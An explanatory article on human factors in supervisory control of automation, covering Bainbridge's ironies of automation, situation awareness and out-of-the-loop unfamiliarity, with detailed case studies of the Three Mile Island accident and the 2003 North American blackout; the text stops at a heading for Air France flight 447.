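# When automation fails and its human supervisor is out of the loop: cases, evidence and design responses

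## Operators who supervise automation, and what it means to be out of the loop

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. It now does much of the routine work in power stations, electricity control rooms, aircraft and some cars, while a person watches it, adjusts its settings and steps in when something happens that it cannot handle. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. It usually works well, but when it does not, the supervisor has to resume the work at short notice, often during an emergency and after hours or even years with little to do. Researchers call that moment a takeover. Since the 1970s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to explain why competent people so often handle takeovers badly.

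The usual phrase for the supervisor's condition is "out of the loop". The loop is an engineer's control loop, in which a person or machine senses the state of a process, compares it with a goal, acts, and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which describes a computer directing planes while the human controller stays out of the loop. The meaning has since blurred. Some writers count drivers as out of the loop once they stop steering and braking, and others only once they stop watching the road. Merat's co-authors, a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, found that they disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on two tests, whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation.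 A driver who monitors without steering is in a middle state, "on the loop".

A broader sense of "out of the loop" is more useful for comparing industries. It covers any operator who no longer acts on a process or no longer follows it closely. Operators who only watch a process, even attentively, respond to changes less well than those who control it. In experiments from the 1970s and 1980s cited by Merat and colleagues, pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the controlled system responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in it.

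### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate every task that can be automated and leave the operator with the rest. The remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and perhaps nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing them. The result is the paper's central irony, that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator.

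Two of the operator's remaining jobs are monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how much to correct and when, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. If the process then starts to swing, the operator must work out whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong already.

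Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People best recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching alone cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first supervisors, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Supervisors also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this.

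Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for operators to monitor automation effectively. She relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can, an operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

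Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. Operators who have kept their skill know that they can take over, and without that knowledge the job is boring yet carries a lot of responsibility.

How much a person can contribute depends on the time available. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening. Between these extremes, thoroughly drilled responses may give the operator more time. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely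 needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Much of the paper is reasoning from a few studies, and control rooms are usually busier than vigilance laboratories. The reasoning has held up better than one might expect, but people have sometimes applied it to new settings before they had enough data. In 2018, for example, Merat and colleagues remarked that people commonly asserted, without concrete evidence, that more automation in cars makes drivers less able to intervene.

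Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object instead to treating people as unreliable components. They trace this habit to the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 method divided tasks between people and machines according to which did them better. They think the variability of human work keeps imperfect designs running, because people adapt where the designers misunderstood the job. Bainbridge also thought Fitts's method was insufficient, because it ignores how person and machine fit together and how the person stays capable. After an accident, then, it is worth asking what the design had left the operator able to do.

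### Situation awareness

An operator who takes over has to know what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this knowledge situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A pilot may perceive that the altitude reading is falling, understand that the autopilot is no longer holding the aircraft level, and anticipate that the aircraft will be dangerously low in two minutes. Each level builds on the one before, and a person can fail at any of them, for example by reading the altitude correctly but misunderstanding why it is falling.

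Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the loss of situation awareness under automation to poor displays, to complacency and lapses of vigilance, and to the loss of mental engagement that comes with watching. Operators are also bad at noticing the loss. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers she also cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. She explains that both can be true because a driver relieved of steering can look around more but at other times stops paying attention, so awareness becomes more variable. The survey records only what drivers believed, but together with the meta-analysis it gives little reason to rely on operators to know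 when they have lost awareness.

### Stages, levels and degree of automation

"Automated" covers a wide range of arrangements. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing them by which of four stages of human work the automation takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each stage the automation can have more or less authority, which they called its level.

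| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows the soil moisture in every bed | Shows only the beds that look dry |
| Analysing it | Gives a range of dates by which each bed may dry out | Gives a single verdict, "dry by tomorrow" |
| Choosing an action | Offers several watering plans | Selects one plan and goes ahead unless the gardener cancels |
| Carrying it out | Opens a valve when the gardener presses a button | Opens and closes all the valves unaided |

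The stages are partly independent. A gardener can diagnose dry soil and let the system decide how much to water, or let the system diagnose it and then water by hand. But a system with full authority to choose must also carry out its choice, since otherwise it has only made a recommendation.

Choosing also differs from analysing because it involves a trade-off. The gardener can check a diagnosis by putting a finger in the soil, but deciding whether to water means weighing wasted water against the risk of dead tomatoes. The designer may have weighed these differently from the gardener, so the automation can seem wrong to its user even when its diagnosis is right.

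The degree of automation combines stages and levels. With everything else equal, it rises when the automation reaches a later stage or gains authority within a stage. A system that diagnoses and decides therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses at the same level. But the degree of automation has no unit of measurement, so there is no way to say whether a system that gives a very assertive diagnosis and no advice is more automated than one that gives a tentative diagnosis and mild advice.

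### Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity

Wickens calls the weakness that supervisors show when automation fails "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity". It has three parts: supervisors are poor at noticing problems, they understand the situation poorly, and their skills have faded.

Operators fail to notice problems largely because of complacency, which means checking a reliable automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. Calling them complacent can be unfair, though. Someone who looks less often at a machine that has never gone wrong is using limited attention sensibly, and it is much easier after an accident than before it to say how many checks would have been enough. Automation can also hide trouble, as Bainbridge pointed out, because an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, the controller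 opens the inlet a little further each hour and the displayed level stays steady. Once the inlet is fully open, the level drops, and a problem that began long before looks sudden to the operator.

An operator who has noticed a problem may still understand it poorly. People who run a process by hand remember what they did and why, and they see how the process responded. According to Bainbridge, they keep in mind more conclusions about what the process will do next than readings. A supervisor has to form these conclusions from scratch while the alarm is sounding. A good mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, helps, but complex automation makes one hard to form. Endsley adds that a system that keeps learning in use can change without its users knowing, making a once accurate model wrong.

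Faded skill affects the response itself. An operator may see the problem at once, diagnose it correctly and still handle the controls badly.

These weaknesses need not occur together. An operator can lose track of a process within one shift, whereas skill fades over a longer period without practice. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday may still miss a warning today, and a louder alarm would help. It would not help an alert pilot who is badly out of practice.

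### Why reliability makes failures harder to handle

If an automated system fails once every 100 hours, an operator who works 1,500 hours a year will see about fifteen failures a year and learn to look out for them. If engineers improve the system until it fails once every 10,000 hours, the same operator will see a failure about once every seven years, and some operators will change jobs without ever seeing one. People are slower to detect what they do not expect, so the improvement also leaves the operator less ready for the failures that remain. Researchers use the term "first failure" for the first breakdown an operator sees in a system that has been reliable until then, and "black swan" for a rare failure that the operator does not expect at all.

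Endsley (2017) argued in *From Here to Autonomy* that as designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. In her 2023 paper, she wrote that more automation includes automation of more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels, and over longer sequences of tasks. A related claim, which Wickens called the lumberjack effect, is that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

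The more reliable system may still be safer overall. Suppose the operator in the example used to mishandle one failure in fifty and now mishandles one in two. Mishandled failures would become rarer, going from one in 5,000 hours to one in 20,000. But total harm could rise if the remaining failures were much more severe.

Endsley cites a study of large airlines that counted 26 accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which the crew struggled to understand the automation and work with it properly. These accidents are good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they cannot show whether automation made flying safer or more dangerous on balance, because nobody can list the flights on which it prevented a crash.

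### What counts as an automation failure

Any such count also depends on the definition of failure. The simplest kind is a fault, as when a valve in the garden sticks open or a sensor stops working. In other cases every part works, but the system meets a situation its designers did not anticipate, such as frost, and waters frozen beds. The automation may also behave as its designers intended but surprise its user. For example, a gardener who does not know that the system skips watering when rain is forecast may conclude that it is broken.

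Manufacturers have an obvious interest in the narrow meaning of *automation failure*, which covers only faults. The broad meaning is more useful to the person in charge, since any of these events may force a takeover, so much of the research on supervisors uses it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which draws its examples from aviation, focuses on the display. It argues that the main task of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation "performs as designed" and a safety event still follows.

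An accident can fit several of these descriptions at once. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that could push the nose down, and Hollnagel and Dekker recount that neither pilots nor airlines knew it existed. In two fatal crashes, a sensor gave false readings and the software responded to them as its programmers had specified. The crews had no reason to expect this behaviour, so a better sensor would have solved only part of the problem.

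## Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, four years before Bainbridge published her paper, the control-room crew at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania misread the state of the reactor for more than two hours while its cooling water drained away. About half of the core melted. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, ranks the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and its October 1979 report reconstructed the accident minute by minute.

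### The accident

The reactor heated water in a closed circuit, the primary system. This water passed its heat to a second circuit, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The primary water had to stay liquid at almost 600°F, so the plant kept it at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure. It held water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opened automatically if the pressure rose too far.

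At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps feeding water to the second circuit stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. The primary water could no longer pass its heat to the second circuit, so it grew hotter and expanded, and about three seconds later the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay in the fuel. The pressure then fell, and at about 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

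A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, so it went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators could have stopped the leak from the control room at any time by closing a second valve in the same pipe, the block valve, but they saw no reason to.

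Backup feedwater pumps had started automatically, but someone had left two valves closed between these pumps and the steam generators, where the two circuits exchange heat. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The Kemeny commission concluded that the delay had little effect on the outcome, except that it distracted the crew.

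Two minutes into the accident, the pressure in the primary system had fallen far enough to start the emergency injection pumps, which forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was climbing fast, and two and a half minutes later operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

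By then more than 100 alarms had gone off, and the crew had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. Another operator, Craig Faust, told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

There were clues to the leak among all this. The escaping steam ran into a drain tank, but the tank's gauges were behind the main panels, out of sight of the operators' desks. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, and a plant procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The crew discounted the reading because a small leak they already knew about had kept that pipe hot for some time. At 4:11 an alarm showed high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building, another sign of a leak.

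At about 5 a.m. the four pumps that circulated the primary water began to vibrate because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. To prevent damage to the pumps, the crew shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The mixture had still been carrying heat away from the fuel. Once the flow stopped, the steam and water separated, the water level dropped below the top of the core and the fuel overheated.

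Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, and Frederick testified that the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift. The crew took almost another hour to restart emergency injection at a high rate.

The crew had about 100 minutes before the core began to uncover, far longer than the several minutes Bainbridge thought enough for a diagnosis. But they had decided early on that the system held too much water, and they interpreted later evidence to fit that belief. A newcomer, who had not spent the night working from that explanation, was the first to try something else.

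Experts outside the control room also struggled, even though they had days to think and no alarms sounding around them. The overheated fuel cladding had reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which collected at the top of the reactor vessel. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, NRC officials believed for a time that this bubble could explode, although there was never enough oxygen for that.

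### Why cutting back the cooling water seemed right

The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. Operators judged the level from the pressurizer instead, assuming that the core was covered if the pressurizer held enough water.

For most leaks this assumption works. If a pipe breaks low in the primary system, water runs out and both the pressure and the pressurizer level fall. A leak through the top of the pressurizer is different:

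1. Steam escapes from the cushion, so the pressure drops throughout the primary system, and water moves towards the opening.
2. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. At 580°F, for example, it starts to boil once the pressure falls below about 1,300 psi.
3. Steam bubbles form in the hottest parts of the system. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles push more water up into the pressurizer.
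4. The pressurizer level rises while the total amount of water in the system falls.

The gauge was accurate, then, but it no longer indicated whether the core was covered.

The crew's training made the rising level look dangerous. If the pressurizer fills completely, the steam cushion disappears and the plant "goes solid". Water hardly compresses, so a slight change in temperature or volume can then change the pressure sharply. Instructors had taught operators to avoid going solid, which is a sensible rule for a healthy plant. Frederick was following that rule, and he told the commission that the rising level had convinced him the injection was excessive.

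The written procedures did not correct him. Those for a loss of coolant led operators to expect the pressurizer level to fall with the pressure. The procedure that mentioned a hot pipe treated an open relief valve as a valve problem, and none described a major loss of coolant at the top of the pressurizer, with the level rising. The crew had trained on a simulator belonging to Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, but according to the Kemeny commission it could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure.

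The commission still thought that the operators should have recognised the leak, because the pressure kept falling while the coolant temperature stayed roughly constant. An engineer comparing the two readings could have worked out that the water was close to boiling. The crew had both readings, but they had no instrument that compared them and did not routinely compare them themselves. In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, blames equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition. That is accurate, but it leaves open whether a different crew would have understood it. Another crew had already faced nearly the same situation.

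### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, was running at only 7 to 9 percent power. That figure comes from testimony by Babcock & Wilcox engineer Joseph Kelly, published by the NRC. He said a control system apparently sent an erroneous signal that shut a feedwater valve and left one steam generator without water. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stayed open. An NRC catalogue of events that might have led to severe core damage gives the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The pressure in the primary system fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to an NRC summary of valve malfunctions.

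As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose and the operators cut back the emergency injection. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor had been producing little power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown, and the core was not damaged.

The shift supervisor that night, Mike Derivan, later defended the Pennsylvania crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He had an obvious reason to sympathise with them, but two crews working for different companies had made the same mistake with the same design of reactor, which makes it hard to blame a few careless people. Davis-Besse also shows that a crew could recover from the mistake, although under easier conditions.

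In November 1977 Kelly, who worked for the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memorandum recommending clearer instructions to operators about when to stop emergency injection. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn wrote a stronger one, warning that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Other staff worried that Dunn's advice might make plants go solid, the same fear that later misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Their worry delayed the correction, and the company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memorandum.

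The regulator also missed its chance to act on the Davis-Besse event. The event had shown that operators at any plant of this type might turn off emergency cooling during a leak, which was more important than the faulty relay. But Davis-Besse had reported the event and repaired the circuit, so it was easy to regard the matter as one plant's equipment problem. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pressing concerns about Davis-Besse, took them to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

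### An imperfect example of a failed takeover

Three Mile Island often comes up in discussions of supervisors and automation, and Wickens later drew on it when he argued for designing for the unexpected. The case is more complicated than automation failing and a person taking over badly. Of the two automatic devices that mattered most that night, only the relief valve failed, and the crew did not close the block valve as they needed to. They also overrode the emergency injection, which was working and needed no intervention. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the injection pumps running.

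The crew at Three Mile Island had to understand what was happening in the reactor to know which device to trust. A rule that operators should leave automation alone in an emergency would have saved the core, but it would have done nothing about the open valve.

Of the three parts of out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, poor understanding best fits the accident. The crew also failed to notice the open valve, but this had little to do with complacency, since a light was misleading and the gauges were out of sight. Faded skill explains almost nothing. The operators were alert, acted within minutes and handled the controls competently, though in pursuit of the wrong aim. There is also little reason to think that years of automatic operation had dulled them, since Unit 2 had been in commercial service for only about three months. They lacked experience of a reactor in this condition, which nobody can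 get by experimenting on a real plant.

### What changed afterwards

The first remedy came in early April 1979, when the NRC ordered operators of Babcock & Wilcox plants to keep emergency injection running, in most cases until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. This replaced the pressurizer level with a better test of whether the core had enough liquid water.

The emergency procedures in use in 1979 were event-based. The operator first decided what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then opened the procedure for that event. If the diagnosis was wrong, the steps were likely to be wrong too, and a combination of faults might match no procedure. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to adopt symptom-based procedures, which start from the condition of the plant, whatever caused it. Operators check whether the chain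 reaction has stopped, whether the core is covered and whether its heat can be removed, and they restore whichever of these is failing.

In the version of the new procedure for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, one of the main symptoms is that the coolant has lost its margin below boiling, and the response is to start full emergency injection. At Three Mile Island the coolant reached that point about six minutes into the accident. A crew following the new procedure would have turned the injection pumps back up then, without first having to find the leak.

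Operators still need a diagnosis eventually, if only to find the valve that will stop the leak. Many plants therefore kept event-based instructions for recovery and added a continuous check of the vital conditions. If one of those conditions deteriorates, the check takes priority over the instructions. Symptom-based procedures also depend on operators being able to see the symptoms. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami cut power to many of the control-room instruments, and the operators had to work without many of their readings.

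The NRC required control rooms to have a reliable indication of the relief valve's actual position and a meter showing how far the coolant was from boiling. It also required instruments to detect inadequate cooling of the core, which in many plants included a gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. Owners had to review their control rooms against human-factors guidelines and install a display that showed the most important safety readings together. Each shift gained a technical adviser, usually an engineer, who could assess the whole plant without having to operate the controls. The adviser gave crews some of the help that the arriving supervisor had provided by chance.

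Simulator training changed more slowly. In 1979 many operators, including the Three Mile Island crew, practised on a simulator modelled on another plant. A 1987 NRC rule required plants to provide replicas of their own control rooms as simulators by 1991. Candidates for an operator's licence also had to show on a simulator that they could handle emergencies. Crews could now practise combinations of faults that their instructors had once left out. Researchers later used nuclear simulators for experiments on automation.

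The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to police its own standards. The NRC also lists programmes for collecting and quickly sharing operating experience. Had such programmes existed earlier, the warning from Davis-Besse might have reached Three Mile Island.

The NRC credits the reforms as a whole with making reactors significantly safer. No other US commercial reactor core melted in the following forty years, but such accidents were rare before 1979 too. The agency also tightened equipment standards and inspections over the same period, so no one can tell from this record how much the new procedures or displays contributed.

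In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant lost all its feedwater, and the relief valve again opened and failed to close properly. The new safety display was out of service, but this time an operator soon closed the block valve as a precaution.

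## The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The US and Canadian governments investigated together. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

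At about 14:14, the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, who had more alarms than they could read, FirstEnergy's operators then received none, and for almost an hour and a half there is no clear sign that any of them realised the software had failed.

### What a grid control room does

Electricity was too expensive to store in bulk in 2003, so power stations had to generate it as customers used it. Operators have little control over the route it takes, because current divides among all the available lines. If one line shuts down, its share moves to the others at once. A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground, and automatic switches disconnect the line, or "trip" it.

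Control-room operators watch the flows and voltages on their part of the grid and ask power stations to change their output when necessary. Their main rule is that the grid must always be able to survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it can survive another.

Operators need two kinds of software to follow this rule. The alarm system scans readings from across the grid and alerts the operators when a switch opens or a reading passes a limit. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so operators rely on alarms to know where to look. The state estimator fits the available measurements to a mathematical model of the network and calculates the voltage at each point and the flow on each line. Contingency analysis software then uses these results to simulate the loss of each important line or generator and lists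 the overloads that would follow. The estimator's model has to include the correct status of each line. If a line has tripped but the model still treats it as in service, the measurements will not fit and the estimator may not find a usable solution.

Suppose a line trips while all of this is working. An alarm sounds, and the operator sees which line it was. Contingency analysis shows that losing another line would overload a third line. The operator then has half an hour to raise output at a nearby power station, cancel some power sales or, as a last resort, cut off some customers (load shedding).

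The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) also oversaw FirstEnergy. It was the reliability coordinator for 37 control areas, including FirstEnergy's, and ran its own state estimator.

### The afternoon of 14 August

MISO's estimator failed first. At about 12:15 it produced a poor solution because its model still included an Indiana line that had tripped. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while looking for the fault, corrected the model and had good results by 13:07, but forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. MISO staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had also tripped, and the estimator failed again for the same reason. An operator wrongly said that the Ohio line was in service, and nobody settled the question until MISO telephoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, at about 15:29. The estimator was not fully back in automatic use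 until 16:04.

FirstEnergy's operators were busy with low voltages. Between 13:13 and 13:28, one of them called nine power-station operators to ask for help raising the voltage. At 13:31 a large generating unit at Eastlake, on the shore of Lake Erie, shut down, which made voltages around Cleveland harder to support.

Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The computer running it failed at 14:41. A standby computer took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main computer at 15:08. The alarm program was still stalled, but their checks showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

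Three high-voltage lines serving the Cleveland and Akron area then hit trees and tripped, all while carrying less than their rated limits.

| Line | Final trip | Load, as a share of emergency limit | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | No record that they knew before the blackout |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | By 15:56, when they mentioned it to PJM |
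| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | 15:45, when a neighbouring utility called |

The operators had plenty of other evidence, most of it by telephone. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called to say that the Star-South Canton line had tripped briefly and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there were no alarms. AEP's staff then dismissed their own equipment's record of the trip as a "fluke".

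From about 15:35, operators at power stations reported voltage spikes, and the operator at the Perry nuclear plant said something was wrong. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble on another company's system. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." A few minutes later the shift supervisor warned a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. But when PJM called at 15:56 to say that another major line, Sammis-Star, was dangerously overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it, perhaps partly because it was using an emergency limit for that line about 20 percent higher than PJM's. Its staff still thought AEP must have lost something important.

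By then, cutting off customers was probably the only remedy left. The investigators' simulations showed that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the demand there, would have averted the blackout if FirstEnergy had done it before Sammis-Star tripped. Elsewhere, though, the Task Force wrote that it might already have been too late by 15:46. The amount required was growing quickly as more lines failed, so the 1,500-megawatt figure is best read as a minimum. Nobody at FirstEnergy tried to shed load, and the company had no automatic load shedding and few switches for doing it remotely.

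Smaller lines had been overloading and tripping since 15:39. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star tripped too, although it had not touched anything, because its protective equipment responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Equipment on other lines then tripped them in the same way, and power surged around the region through the lines still in service. No operator could have stopped the cascade at that stage. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down, most of them in the last few minutes.

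### Why a quiet screen looked like a healthy grid

Operators can normally take an absence of alarms to mean that nothing important has changed. FirstEnergy's operators could no longer do so after their alarm program failed at 14:14, but their screens gave no sign of the failure, and the system had no separate alarm to warn of it. Bainbridge had pointed out twenty years earlier that somebody has to notice when an alarm system stops working, but nobody in this control room had that job.

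The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings for most of the afternoon and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the tripped lines by going through their displays one by one, but they had no reason to start such a tedious search. Their control room also lacked the large wall map of lines and power stations that many others had, where a tripped line might have stood out.

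The silent alarms also affected how the operators judged other evidence. An operator who believes the alarms are working may reasonably doubt a caller who reports a tripped line that the system doesn't show, while one who knows they have failed will take the call seriously. But the calls kept coming, from people in different places with different instruments, and by the second call from AEP it would have been sensible to check the line directly.

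Signs of the computer failure also appeared inside the control room. When both computers were down, the pens on many paper charts drew flat lines, and tests suggested that screens could have taken up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The investigators found no evidence that anyone noticed the charts. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but nobody has established when the operator wrote the entry. Operators worked in separate rooms and kept their own handwritten logs, so one person's clue seldom reached another. The alarms had also failed before, which should have made people quicker to suspect them.

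In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley cites this blackout as an out-of-the-loop failure. The operators did fail to notice what was happening, but they don't quite fit the usual picture of a bored, inattentive supervisor. They were working hard on the voltage problem they knew about, and they fell out of the loop because the automation that directed their attention had stopped. Skill loss also explains little, because they had never had the relevant skill. FirstEnergy trained its operators on the job, without a simulator, and they had never been through a major disturbance.

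### How much the alarms mattered

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups, which included poor awareness at FirstEnergy and trees too close to its lines. At the Harding-Chamberlin site, investigators found the remains of a tree at least 42 feet tall under a line about 46 feet up, and thought the living tree had been taller. Near the Star-South Canton line, they found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the strip that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. The company cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. If it had cut these trees in time, the alarm failure would probably have been a minor computer problem.

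FirstEnergy had also not studied its grid well enough. Just before the first of the three lines tripped, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 simulated losses, so it was within the rules, but it had little margin for further failures. After Harding-Chamberlin tripped, losing the Perry nuclear plant would have brought the Cleveland area close to voltage collapse. The investigators could find no plan for handling that loss.

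The remaining group of causes involved the organisations that should have helped. MISO received signals that switches had opened on the Harding-Chamberlin line, but its software did not link them to the loss of a line, and its staff learned of the trip only that evening. Weak rules also contributed. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, wrote the reliability standards, but compliance was voluntary and no standard covered trees near power lines.

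Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators their best chance of containing the problem, but it is far from certain that the operators would have taken it. They would have had about 26 minutes before the next major line tripped, and an hour before the cascade, but they would still have had to work out what to do. The company's contingency analysis had been troublesome since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had questions, and nobody consulted it that afternoon. Even after 15:45, when the operators knew that the grid was in trouble, they did not declare an emergency or cut off any customers.

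### What changed afterwards

In February 2004 NERC ordered FirstEnergy to repair the alarm software, run contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes, and be able to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an instruction. It ordered MISO to make its estimator reliable and to give its operators a live view of which lines were in service. It also required operators across the industry to do five days of emergency training a year with realistic simulations.

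The Task Force made 46 recommendations. It wanted computer staff to get operators' consent before changing anything that affected the operators' monitoring tools, and both groups to practise recognising malfunctioning automation. It also asked for legal protection for operators who shed load under approved guidelines, because earlier investigations had found operators reluctant to cut off customers even when the whole system was at risk.

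Some of the 2004 recommendations repeated advice from investigations of earlier blackouts, which had called for display boards, full simulators and controls for shedding large amounts of load quickly. NERC had no effective way of checking whether anyone had followed that advice. The most important recommendation in 2004 was therefore to make the standards compulsory. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007, with fines for breaking them. It took until 2018 for a NERC standard to close the specific gap in FirstEnergy's control room by requiring grid operators to have a monitor that warns them when their alarm software fails.

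### The Iberian blackout of 2025

By contrast, the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had mainly electrical causes, according to the summary of an expert panel's final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. These included oscillations, poor voltage control and the disconnection of generators. The summary does not list operators' lack of awareness as a cause, although Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists poor visibility of small, scattered generators as one of the failures. The cascade lasted only about 90 seconds, so even fully informed operators would have had very little time to act.

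## Air France flight 447, 2009

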